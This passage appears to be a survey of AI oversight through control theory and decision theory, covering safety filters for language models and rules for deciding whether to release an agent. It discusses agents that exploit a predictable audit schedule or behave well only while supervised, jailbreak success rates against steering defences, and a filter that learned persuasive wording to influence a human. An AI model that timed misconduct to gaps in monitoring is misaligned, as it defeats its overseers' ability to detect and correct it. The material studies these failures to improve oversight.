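The second description is closer to what happens during optimisation, because people have usually finished rating answers by then. The reward model is the sensor, and the controller improves its reading. A thermostat mounted above a radiator will hold its own reading at 20 degrees while the rest of the room stays cold. Over-optimisation is worse, because the sensor's error grows as the controller pushes the model away from the kinds of answers people rated. Collecting fresh ratings during training recalibrates the sensor and brings people back into the feedback loop.

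*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to PPO for models with under 500 million parameters. It treats each update as one turn of a loop with three connected signals: the reward, the KL divergence from the reference policy, and the importance ratio, which compares an answer's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that produced it. The paper adds controls on these signals to make training less sensitive to reward model errors.

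Renaming the parts of RLHF does not make it safer, so the vocabulary of control theory is useful only if it leads to better designs. There are some signs that it does. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues report that researchers have improved training with PID controllers, which respond to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. These controllers damped the oscillations of standard training methods and reached a solution faster. They help training minimise a given loss, but do not correct the loss if it is wrong.

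The labels can also overstate what a method does. Nosrati and colleagues classify activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal signals, as state feedback. The basic version they describe adds the same vector whatever those signals are, so an engineer would call it open-loop. They acknowledge that steering methods generally lack formal guarantees. "Feedback" better describes later methods that check whether the state has left an acceptable region, including those based on barrier functions.

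### Targets, sensors and opponents

A controller needs a target. In the training layer of Perrier's toy model, the target is a list of ideal weights, but anyone who knew those weights could install them directly. A target score is easier to state, but it is a proxy and has the usual problems of one. Perrier answers that Goodhart's law threatens every approach based on optimisation, and that control theory has tools for handling worst-case errors. Those tools protect only against errors within a stated range, so they do not help with an aim that the designers forgot to list.

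The controller also needs to observe the state. A developer can read every weight and internal signal in its own model, but nobody can reliably tell from these what the model is aiming at. The engineers at the company may see only text and actions. The two agents in the earlier dashboard example are in different states but produce identical outputs, so watching alone will not distinguish them. Deliberately breaking the dashboard during a test might, so what overseers can observe depends partly on the inputs they try.

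Ordinary control theory also assumes that the plant does not study its controller. The wind that disturbs an aircraft, for example, does not depend on the autopilot's strategy. But suppose the company audits every fifth job and its agent has worked out the schedule. The agent can take shortcuts in the other four jobs without risk, even though the audit rate is 20%. If the engineers choose jobs at random, the same rate may deter it. If the agent gains 1 from an undetected shortcut and loses 9 when caught, shortcuts have a negative expected value at any random audit rate above 10%.

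This is a problem in game theory, because each side's best choice depends on the other's. The engineer Chong, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), calls the AI control problem one of "controlling controllers". Perrier recommends dynamic games, in which several controllers act on a shared state over time. In the zero-sum version, the controller minimises a cost function that an opponent maximises. This protects against the worst disturbance, but it can be needlessly cautious with an agent whose aims mostly match the company's, as Wiener's remarks on Nelson suggest. The general version allows partly shared aims, but the designers must know what those aims are, and Perrier concedes that the resulting equations can be very hard to solve.

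### Variety and good regulators

Some results in cybernetics seem to limit what any overseer can achieve. One is W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which concerns how many different responses a regulator needs. Suppose 100 different faults can occur and the engineers have 10 fixes. If no fix gives the same result for two different faults, there will be at least 10 different results, whichever fixes the engineers choose. An overseer who can only approve or reject therefore seems unable to control an agent that can do thousands of things.

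The law is so strict because of its condition about results, which often doesn't hold. For example, restoring the servers from a backup gives the same result after many different mistakes. The company can also reduce the variety it faces by limiting the agent to 20 commands. The law is a serious obstacle for an overseer who wants to steer every action precisely, but a much smaller one if the overseer only needs to prevent harm and can safely stop the agent.

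A related result by Touchette and Lloyd, which Yampolskiy also quotes, has the same gap. Each bit of information a controller gathers lets it reduce a system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without that information. But a controller can sometimes reduce disorder a great deal without any information. For example, resetting a server to its factory settings removes all uncertainty about its configuration, even if nobody inspects it first.

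Ashby also pointed out that a regulator that responds only to errors cannot be perfect, because without errors it would have nothing to guide it. A thermostat, for example, acts only after the room has cooled slightly. Overseers who learn only from incidents likewise need some incidents to occur, which is tolerable if the result is slow service but not if it is a mistake nobody can undo. To prevent irreversible mistakes, they have to act on warning signs or on tests done beforehand.

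Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem shows that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state, so its responses form a map of the states. A thermostat's map has two entries, "too cold" and "warm enough", and contains no physics. The theorem is often summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot control a superintelligent system because they cannot model it. The theorem requires much less than this suggests. The engineers need a map of the dangers they want to prevent, which need not be a model of everything the agent is thinking. They need more in cases like the delay example, where an overseer with old information has to predict, which a two-entry map cannot do.

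### Yampolskiy's argument against controllability

Yampolskiy goes further and argues that people can never fully control advanced AI. He notes that researchers work on the problem without any proof that it has a solution, and he concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. He distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to "Please stop the car!":

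- Explicit: it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Implicit: it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Aligned: it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Delegated: it does not wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

He argues against explicit control with a paradox. An AI given the order "Disobey!" fails to follow it whether it obeys or disobeys. Under delegated control, the machine decides everything, so people are not in charge. The two types in between trade control against safety without guaranteeing either.

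The paradox proves that no system can carry out every sentence phrased as an order. This is true of human employees too, and it has little bearing on safety. The company loses nothing if its agent answers "Disobey!" with an error message, as long as the agent stops when told to. The argument about delegated control is stronger. A system that acts on its own view of what is good for people has taken over their decisions even if its view is right, and a technical guarantee of good outcomes would not change that.

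Yampolskiy also cites systems that are uncontrollable or unobservable in the engineering sense. But a plant can have states that no input can reach and still be safe. To keep it stable, the controller only needs to be able to influence deviations that would otherwise persist or grow.

Some of the best replies to Yampolskiy appear among the opposing views he quotes. Everitt and Hutter point out that an AI system's designers choose its goals. Baumann adds that they can also choose its internal structure, and that only one approach has to succeed. An engineer can redesign an uncontrollable aircraft, so an impossibility proof has to cover every possible design. Christiano observes that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible. None of these replies shows that control is achievable, and Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved it.

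Yampolskiy also argues that an AI system is unsafe if malicious users can control it, and that if they cannot, the rest of us cannot either. This overlooks the option of giving people different powers, as a company does when it lets engineers but not customers shut down a server. *Position* accordingly lists authority among the requirements for a controllable system. However, permissions protect only the systems that have them. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even a proven safe system would not solve the global problem, since someone could remove its safeguards or build and release an unsafe rival. That argument assumes the release without proving that nobody can prevent it, but it does show that controlling one model is not enough to control the society that uses it.

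Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Yampolskiy holds that partial safety does not exist when human survival is at stake. Yet he also describes an equilibrium in which people give up some capability to keep some control, and says that such a system could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk. Engineers already design aircraft and power stations to a small, stated probability of failure. To do the same for an AI system, they would also need a credible way to estimate that probability.

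## Keeping a model inside a safe set: methods, tests and guarantees

To prevent irreversible mistakes, engineers often specify states that a system must never enter. The remaining states form the safe set. A filter checks the controller's proposed actions, lets most through unchanged and alters any that would take the system out of the safe set. Researchers have recently tried this on language models, with filters that act on words, a model's internal signals or an agent's actions.

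### Barrier functions

A barrier function *h* gives each state *x* a number that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast this number may fall:

*h*(*x*(*t* + 1)) − *h*(*x*(*t*)) ≥ −α·*h*(*x*(*t*))

Here α lies between 0 and 1, so *h* can lose at most a fraction α of its value in one step. If *h* starts at zero or above, it cannot become negative. With α = 0 it cannot fall at all, and with α = 1 it can fall to zero in one step.

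Suppose the company wants to keep the load on a server at or below 90%. It sets *h* = 90 − *x*, where *x* is the load, and chooses α = 0.3. The load is now 70%, so *h* is 20 and may fall by at most 6. The agent proposes jobs that would add 15 points. The filter looks for the addition *u* that is closest to 15 and obeys the condition:

minimise (*u* − 15)² subject to *u* ≤ 6

The answer is 6 points. A proposal to add 4 points would have passed unchanged. If the agent keeps asking for 15 points, the load rises to 76%, then 80.2%, then 83.1%, and continues to approach 90% without reaching it. With α = 1, it would rise to 85% and then to exactly 90%, where any surge would break the limit.

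The method works only if every safe state has at least one action that satisfies the condition. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function only if this holds.

### States that can still be kept safe

A state can look fine when it is already too late to prevent a failure. Suppose a log file is growing by 4 gigabytes a minute, and the agent can cut that rate by 1 gigabyte a minute each minute. The file will grow by another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 gigabytes before it stops. If the disk has 5 gigabytes free, it still has space, but the agent can't stop it from filling up.

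Reachability analysis identifies such states. It replaces *h* with a value *V*, the lowest level that *h* will ever reach if the controller does its best from now on. In the example, *h* is the free space, which is 5, while *V* is 5 − 6 = −1. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation for calculating *V*:

*V*(*s*) = min{*h*(*s*), max over actions *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))}

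A state's *V* is therefore the lower of its own *h* and the highest *V* the controller can reach next. The states with a negative *V* form the backward reachable set, from which failure is unavoidable. A filter can use *V* to let the agent act freely until its next action would make *V* negative, and then substitute the best recovery action.

A language model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers, compared with two for the disk, so researchers estimate reachability by sampling or by training a neural network. *GenCtrl* (2026) presents a toolkit that uses sampling and reports that the controllability of generative models is fragile.

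### Filters for text

In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) put a barrier filter on the output of Llama 3 8B. Their *h* was a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the larger of its scores for "negative" and "neutral", so the safe set contained only positive text. Before the model chooses each token, the filter tests candidates, sets the probability of any that would break the barrier condition to zero, and rescales the rest. If *h* is 0.5 for the text so far and α is 0.3, the next token must keep *h* at 0.35 or more.

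In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) compared their barrier-control filter with a blacklist, which blocks only tokens that would make the score negative and is the same as setting α to 1. They report that barrier control completed the task with fewer interventions, presumably because it steers the text away earlier from places where most continuations are bad. They also note that the filter can be added without retraining the model. However, the classifier has to score every candidate token.

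In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) tried to predict failures further ahead. They defined failure as text that a classifier rates as more than 50% likely to be offensive, and trained a network to estimate from the model's internal state whether the answer would fail in this way. When the estimated safety is too low, their filter tries small random changes to the internal state and keeps the best one.

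As a monitor on Llama 2 7B, the main version flagged 98% of the offensive answers and correctly passed 75% of the others. Two earlier methods were useless as monitors on this test, since SAP flagged nearly everything and RE-Control almost nothing. On prompts that had produced offensive answers, steering made the following shares inoffensive:

| Model | Better of the two earlier methods | Latent reachability |
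|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% | 85% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 69% |
| Falcon 7B | 30% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 67% |

The answers became less relevant to their prompts. On Ministral, they scored 0.42 on a measure of similarity to the prompt, compared with 0.55 and 0.56 for the earlier methods. In one example, steering replaced a disturbing passage about a child with a question about how it would feel to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

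The experiment has two limitations. First, the same classifier defined failure in training and scored the results, so the table measures how well the filter avoids what the classifier labels as failure. Second, the network predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, which is easier to learn than *V* but does not identify the states from which no intervention could succeed.

### BarrierSteer

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, trained neural networks to separate a model's internal states during harmful answers from those during harmless ones, and used the networks as barrier functions. Their method, BarrierSteer, calculates the smallest change to the state's movement that satisfies the barrier condition. A formula gives this change directly, so steering a token takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP, the most similar earlier method.

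They tested BarrierSteer with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and attack methods for getting models to comply. They trained on 320 kinds of harmful behaviour and tested on 80 others. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the model's score on a school mathematics test, both without and with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack | Mathematics score |
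|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

With SaP, the nine known attacks succeeded 5% to 24% of the time. BarrierSteer reduced these rates to near zero, but the training data included examples of all nine attacks. The adaptive attack, which searches for weaknesses in the defended model and was not in the training data, still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, though this result varied widely between training runs.

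Qwen's mathematics score fell by half. Three other steering methods caused about the same fall, so the drop probably comes from steering this small model's internal state, not from the barrier in particular.

Raising α in BarrierSteer increases protection, whereas in the server example a higher α was more permissive. The effect differs because BarrierSteer acts when the state is already outside the learned safe set. There, *h* is negative, and the condition requires it to rise by at least a fraction α of its distance below zero. On Qwen, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 29% to 77% and lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 38%.

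Barriers are also easy to combine, which would suit a company with several safety requirements. Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm and steered the model using a smooth approximation of the lowest of the 14 barrier values. This reduced the rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with an average rate of 4.7% when they used a single barrier.

A method can also return to an earlier state instead of correcting a bad one. *RBCBF* combines barrier control with rollback, and it chooses how far back in the text to go based on how risk has built up.

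### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A barrier filter may let a system come arbitrarily close to the edge of the safe set. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that becomes infinite at a chosen distance from the edge, so the filter steers the system away before it reaches that distance.

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* models a language model as a system that changes continuously, with a filter that intervenes only on the first token. That token affects the last one through the model's attention mechanism, so the filter influences the toxicity score indirectly, much as a driver changes a car's position by changing its speed. The key result, according to Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, is that a toxicity classifier gives a control barrier function in this setting for almost every choice of weights, under mild technical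 assumptions. Singh and colleagues warn that this result does not certify any particular trained model, so somebody still has to check that model's weights.

The simulation used a transformer with two tokens and a single attention head. The highest possible *h* was 0.5, and the required distance from the edge was 0.1. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the edge was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary barrier. Without disturbance, neither filter let the system cross the edge. When an adversary disturbed the input slightly, the system crossed in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary barrier. Doubling the disturbance raised these rates to 65% and 78%.

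The new filter needed about 56 times as much control effort. It also failed to keep the required distance in 1.3% of undisturbed trials, which should be impossible under the theorem. Singh and colleagues consider it plausible that this happened because the theorem assumes continuous correction, while the simulation corrected at intervals. They make no claim about deployed language models.

### Filters for actions

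An agent's commands usually cause harm through their consequences rather than their wording. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter trained on simulated outcomes. A language model steered a car past obstacles using text descriptions of the road, and *h* was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The filter was a fine-tuned model with only 1 billion parameters.

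| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Best filter with full knowledge of the simulation | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Their filter, ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Filter trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

A guardrail that could only stop the model did not raise the share of safe arrivals, because refusing an action does not steer a car away from an obstacle. In a shopping task with a $50 budget, however, ReGuard did no better than GPT-4o, and both stayed within budget in seven cases out of eight.

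ReGuard's main weakness was that it often classified unsafe actions as safe. It flagged only 56% of the proposed actions after which its own recovery attempts would fail. In the disk example, the same kind of error would be to tell the company that 5 gigabytes is enough.

Pandya and colleagues also had the filter advise a simulated human driver instead of steering the car itself. When the driver listened only to urgent advice, the filter raised the success rate from 26% to 42%, partly by stressing the danger and putting its instructions in capitals. The driver is part of the system being controlled here, and the filter learned which wording would influence him. This is welcome when the only aim is to avoid a crash, but the method would work equally well for a worse aim.

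### What a guarantee covers when the boundary is learned

Tran and colleagues prove that, under a local approximation, their filter keeps the model's internal state in the learned safe set or moves it back there. They add that the guarantee depends on whether the learned barriers capture the intended property. The barriers may not, partly because people or classifiers label whole answers, and training then treats the internal state at every token of a harmful answer as unsafe, even at the tokens of a harmless opening sentence.

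Filtering can also make a classifier less reliable than its test accuracy suggests. This is another case of over-optimising a proxy, here the classifier's score. Suppose 100 answers are harmful and the classifier catches 98 of them. The filter then changes those 98 until the classifier accepts them. If a tenth of them are still harmful in ways the classifier misses, about 12 harmful answers get through instead of two. Making the smallest possible change adds to the problem because it leaves each answer just inside the boundary, where the classifier is least certain.

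A margin can absorb errors of a known size. Singh and colleagues show that if a smooth approximation of a toxicity classifier is always within η of the classifier's score, enforcing a margin larger than η on the approximation keeps the classifier's score safe too. Nobody has a comparable bound on the difference between a classifier's score and what people would call harmful.

ReGuard avoids part of this difficulty because its *h* measures distance to a collision instead of imitating labels. But it needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues say is still an open challenge for many kinds of agent.

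### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), whose co-authors include Bengio and Russell, set out a more ambitious aim in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees, which require three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
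- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. The filters described above indicate how much of each component researchers can now provide for language models, though some were built for other purposes.

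| Work | World model | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | One-step approximation of how the internal state moves | Classifiers trained on labelled answers | Covers the approximation and the learned set |
| Singh and colleagues | Idealised continuous transformer | A smooth toxicity score | Covers the idealised model |
| Pandya and colleagues | Simulators | Distance to a collision, or money left in a budget | None for the trained filter, only test results |

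Some of this work deals with outcomes, but the proofs cover only what happens inside a model. None of the work yet combines all three components for a deployed language model.

The case against the programme is that this gap will not close where it matters most. A specification of "harm" would have to settle the same questions that make the true objective impossible to compute. A proof about an inaccurate world model establishes nothing about the world, and a model for an assistant that talks to millions of people would have to predict what they do with its answers from facts about them that nobody can fully measure.

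Even a simple model can leave out the largest risk. Suppose the filter lets the company's agent delete a copy of a customer record only if three others remain. Each copy is on its own disk, which has a 2% chance of failing in a year, and the engineers replace any lost copy by the end of the day. If the disks fail independently, the chance of losing all three on the same day at some point in a year is about 6 in 100 billion. But if the copies are all in one building with a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down in a year, the true risk is over a million times higher.

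A defender can answer that the company should add fires to the model and keep one copy elsewhere. Engineers can get a useful guarantee by modelling only a bounded domain and accepting a small probability of failure. The proof also makes the independence assumption explicit, so someone can challenge it before a fire happens.

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey this kind of arrangement in power grids, robots and other physical systems. The language model slowly adjusts targets and limits, a fast conventional controller with proven properties runs the machinery, and a filter checks the model's output before it takes effect. Du and Chan treat a mistaken output as a disturbance and assume an upper bound on the probability that the disturbance exceeds any given size. If the fast controller can tolerate such disturbances, the whole system should stay within a range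 that depends on how large the mistakes are and how often the model intervenes.

Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Engineers also have to justify the limit on mistakes. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur less than once in a million outputs, they would need about 3 million test outputs with no serious errors, drawn from the same conditions as live use. That is feasible for a model that adjusts a few settings on a known machine, but much less so for a general-purpose agent, whose users keep giving it new kinds of tasks. The company could plausibly obtain a guarantee that its agent will always leave three copies of a record, but not that the agent will never harm a customer.

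## Choosing when the probabilities are not agreed

A developer that cannot prove its agent will never harm a customer still has to decide whether to release it. It could sell the agent to anyone, offer it to a few closely supervised customers, or keep it in the laboratory. Suppose the payoffs, in some common unit of benefit, depend on what the agent is really like:

| Option | Aligned | Mildly flawed | Harmful |
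|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 20 | −1,000 |
| Limited release | 60 | 30 | −50 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Decision theorists call the three possibilities states. If the developer knew their probabilities, it could choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose everyone agrees on a 9% chance that the agent is mildly flawed, and let *p* be the chance that it is harmful. A full release then has an expected value of 92.8 − 1,100*p*, and a limited release has one of 57.3 − 110*p*. Full release is best when *p* is below about 3.6%, limited release is best from there to about 52%, and above that the developer should not release the agent. Two colleagues who put *p* at 2% and 5% would therefore choose different options, and they may have no test that would settle which estimate is right.

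Knight distinguished risk, which can be measured, from uncertainty, which cannot, to explain why businesses make profits. He argued that competition tends to eliminate profit even when there is risk, because people can plan for it, but that uncertainty prevents this because people have to guess. Later statisticians and economists looked for rules for choosing under such uncertainty.

### Rules that use no probabilities

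The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, a rule that chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst payoffs in the table are −1,000, −50 and 0, so maximin selects the option with 0, which is no release. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote Wald as saying that this kind of solution seems reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

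Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested comparing options by their regret. An option's regret in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. For example, if the agent is aligned, the best payoff is 100 and a limited release has a payoff of 60, so its regret is 40.

| Option | Aligned | Mildly flawed | Harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
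| Full release | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Limited release | 40 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| No release | 100 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Savage's minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is limited release. It differs from maximin here because it counts the benefits lost if an aligned agent is withheld.

However, regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the developer could also build a defence against agents of this kind, worth 60 if they are harmful and −50 otherwise. The best payoff in the harmful state is now 60, so the largest regret of a limited release rises to 110. The largest regret of no release stays at 100, so minimax regret now favours no release. The developer would not choose the defence, because its largest regret is 150, but adding it as an option reverses the ranking of limited release and no release.

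### Using a range of probabilities

These rules ignore partial evidence. Even if everyone agreed that *p* was between 1% and 3%, maximin would still pick no release. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, maxmin expected utility, uses such a range. It values an option *f* at

min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]

Here *C* is the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker considers possible, and *u* measures how good an outcome is. The rule calculates the option's expected utility under each distribution and keeps the lowest. If *C* contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility, and if it contains every distribution, it is maximin. With payoffs as utilities and the chance of a mild flaw still at 9%, the rule gives:

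| Range for *p* | Full release | Limited release | No release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 59.8 | 54.0 | 0 | Full |
| 1% to 5% | 37.8 | 51.8 | 0 | Limited |
| 1% to 60% | −567.2 | −8.7 | 0 | None |

The rule also explains the choices in Ellsberg's urn. A bet on red wins a third of the time, while a bet on black might never win. "Black or yellow" wins two thirds of the time, while "red or yellow" might win only a third of the time. Someone who compares bets by their lowest chance of winning therefore prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

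Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences fit this rule, for some *u* and some *C*, exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Three are fairly standard consistency requirements, such as being able to rank all the options. The other two concern mixtures, in which chance decides between options.

One of these, uncertainty aversion, states that if a person values two options equally, they value a mixture of the two at least as much as either. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Tossing a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning regardless of the proportions, so a person who dislikes ambiguity may prefer it to betting on either colour directly.

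The other, certainty-independence, states that mixing two options with the same constant option does not reverse a preference between them. A constant option gives the same prize, or the same lottery, in every state. The usual theory requires this for mixtures with any option, which rules out a preference for hedging. The theorem shows that aversion to ambiguity can be consistent, but it does not determine which probabilities the developer should include in *C*.

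Many people are less pessimistic than this rule requires. Ellsberg observed that they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they do not expect the worst. He modelled this as a weighted average of an option's expected value under the best estimate and its lowest expected value across the range. If the best estimate of *p* is 2%, the range is 0 to 10% and the best estimate gets three quarters of the weight, the developer acts as if *p* were 4%. It therefore chooses a limited release, although a full one has the higher expected value under its best estimate.

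### Good enough across a wide range

Robust satisficing asks which option is good enough in the most cases. The answer depends on what counts as good enough. This table counts the states in which each option reaches a given payoff:

| Threshold | Full release | Limited release | No release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Limited or none |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | None |
| 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Limited |
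| 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Full |

The developer can get any of the three answers by changing the threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold reflects a real need, such as avoiding any loss, but it also lets someone choose an answer first and then set the threshold to produce it.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine whether the rule makes philosophical sense. They suggest that being robustly good enough could be a minimum requirement. The developer could then use other criteria to choose among the options that meet it, for example by rejecting any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

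They also ask why anyone should settle for an option that is good enough rather than look for the one that is best in the widest range of cases. They answer by comparing probability distributions to voters. Suppose *p* could be anything from 0 to 10%, and each value gets an equal vote. If voters choose only their favourite, limited release beats full release by 64% to 36%. Now suppose the developer splits limited release into two almost identical versions, one slightly better when *p* is below 6.8% and the other slightly better above it. Each version gets 32% of the votes, so full release wins with 36%.

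Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every option that is good enough. If "good enough" means an expected payoff of at least 50, full release gets 39% approval and each version of limited release gets about 66%. Splitting an option no longer changes the result. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this important because people can always divide a policy into more versions. They concede that some other voting method might be better than approval voting and might not need a threshold.

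The argument works only if the threshold is fixed. Researchers who use robust satisficing often define "good enough" as low regret, so that decision-makers won't look foolish in retrospect. Under that definition, adding an option can change which of the others pass. Mogensen and Thorstad also object that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. Runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, yet every choice would have zero regret.

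### Robust Decision Making

In practice, the developer would have to consider far more than three states. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000, uses computer simulations to test strategies against many possible futures, whereas traditional scenario planning considers only two or three.

In 2000, Robalino and Lempert used RDM to study when governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. As Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, the analysis had these steps:

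1. Build a model and propose strategies. The model simulated a varied population choosing how to use energy. The strategies were a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
2. Set plausible ranges for the unknowns. For instance, a parameter linking economic growth to energy costs could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.1. A search algorithm selected 1,611 combinations of values to represent the rest.
3. Run the strategies through the scenarios. The researchers varied the five unknowns that mattered most to the decision and calculated each strategy's regret.
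4. Find the conditions in which a strategy does badly. The tax alone could do worse than the combined policy if people's preferences varied and either new technologies benefited from economies of scale or people learned about them by adopting them.
5. Search the full range of possibilities for counterexamples, use any that turn up to revise the strategies or scenarios, and repeat.

Robalino and Lempert also mapped which probabilities favour each strategy. The combined policy was preferable if severe climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely. Readers who disagree about the probabilities can therefore check whether their disagreement affects the choice.

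The developer could apply the same cycle to the release decision. Suppose a limited release of a harmful agent has a payoff of −10 for each week until someone notices the harm, so the −50 in the table assumes five weeks. The developer wants an expected payoff of at least 40, and tries values of *p* from 0 to 10% and delays from 1 to 50 weeks. Limited release falls short of 40 only when harm is fairly likely and people are slow to notice it. If *p* is 5%, this happens when the delay exceeds 28 weeks, and if *p* is 10%, when it exceeds 11.

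The developer could then revise the plan so that access ends after eight weeks unless an audit finds no harm. If the audit reduces the payoff by 3 and always detects harm, the expected payoff stays above 40 in every scenario. In the next round, the developer would examine what happens if the audit fails to detect harm.

Lempert and his colleagues have written that RDM narrows a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs rather than determining the best strategy. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says that the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions, and calls the process "deliberation with analysis". He also wants it to help stakeholders learn and reach a consensus. It is hard to tell whether the method leads to better long-term outcomes because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, it is too new for anyone to have observed the long-term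 effects of the policies it has informed. Existing evaluations cover how decision-makers use and perceive the tools.

### Adaptive pathways and signposts

A strategy can also include plans for changing course. Haasnoot and colleagues published a method for this, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, in 2013. A pathway is a sequence of actions in which each action remains in place until it stops meeting the objective. Planners track measurements, called signposts, to see when an action is about to stop meeting the objective. They also choose triggers, the values of those measurements at which they will take the next action.

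The developer could start with a limited release and use the rate of serious violations in audited jobs as a signpost. It would move to a full release if the rate were very low, withdraw the agent if the rate were high, and otherwise keep the limits in place. Suppose the decision covers two periods of equal length, the payoffs in the original table apply to each, and the signpost reveals the agent's true state by the end of the first.

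| Plan | Aligned | Mildly flawed | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release in both periods | 120 | 60 | −100 |
| Limited release, then adapt | 160 | 60 | −50 |
| No release in either period | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every state, adapting is at least as good as keeping the limits, and in two of them it is better. This depends on the signpost being reliable, though. If the agent behaves well while it has only a few supervised customers and badly afterwards, the developer will expand the release at the wrong time. The trigger also has to leave enough time to act, and the first step must be reversible. For example, the developer cannot withdraw a model that customers have already downloaded.

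Maximin would still reject the adaptive plan, however good its other payoffs, because its worst payoff is −50 and that of no release is 0. RDM and adaptive pathways also take bad outcomes seriously, but do not base the decision on the worst one alone. RDM tests a strategy across the whole range of scenarios, and a bad result is a reason to look for a better strategy. Adaptive pathways limit the initial commitment and increase it only if the evidence is good.

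### Maximin's caution and the list of states

If a limited release could gain a million and lose only 1, maximin would still choose not to release. Wiener criticised this kind of caution with his example of Nelson. Maximin makes more sense when the worst outcome is ruin and the possible gains are small by comparison.

Maxmin expected utility is less extreme, but Mogensen and Thorstad think it still gives too much influence to the most pessimistic distribution. They imagine two tax policies that perform about equally well at the extremes, while one does much better under moderate conditions. The rule selects the other policy if it is even slightly better in the worst case.

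Maximin also depends heavily on which states are listed. Suppose the table gains a state in which a careless rival will fill any gap in the market. In that state, no release is worth −80 and either kind of release is worth −20. The worst payoff of no release is now −80, so maximin now selects limited release. No release had looked safe only because the table gave it a payoff of 0 in every state.

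No rule can account for a state that nobody has thought of. Analysts using RDM try to reduce this problem by generating many scenarios and encouraging participants to propose new ones, but some possibilities will always be missing. Mogensen and Thorstad mention an argument that strategies that do well across many known scenarios are more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, though they are not sure whether to endorse it. The argument seems plausible when the unknown dangers resemble the known ones, but there is little reason to expect it to hold otherwise.

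### The Bayesian objection

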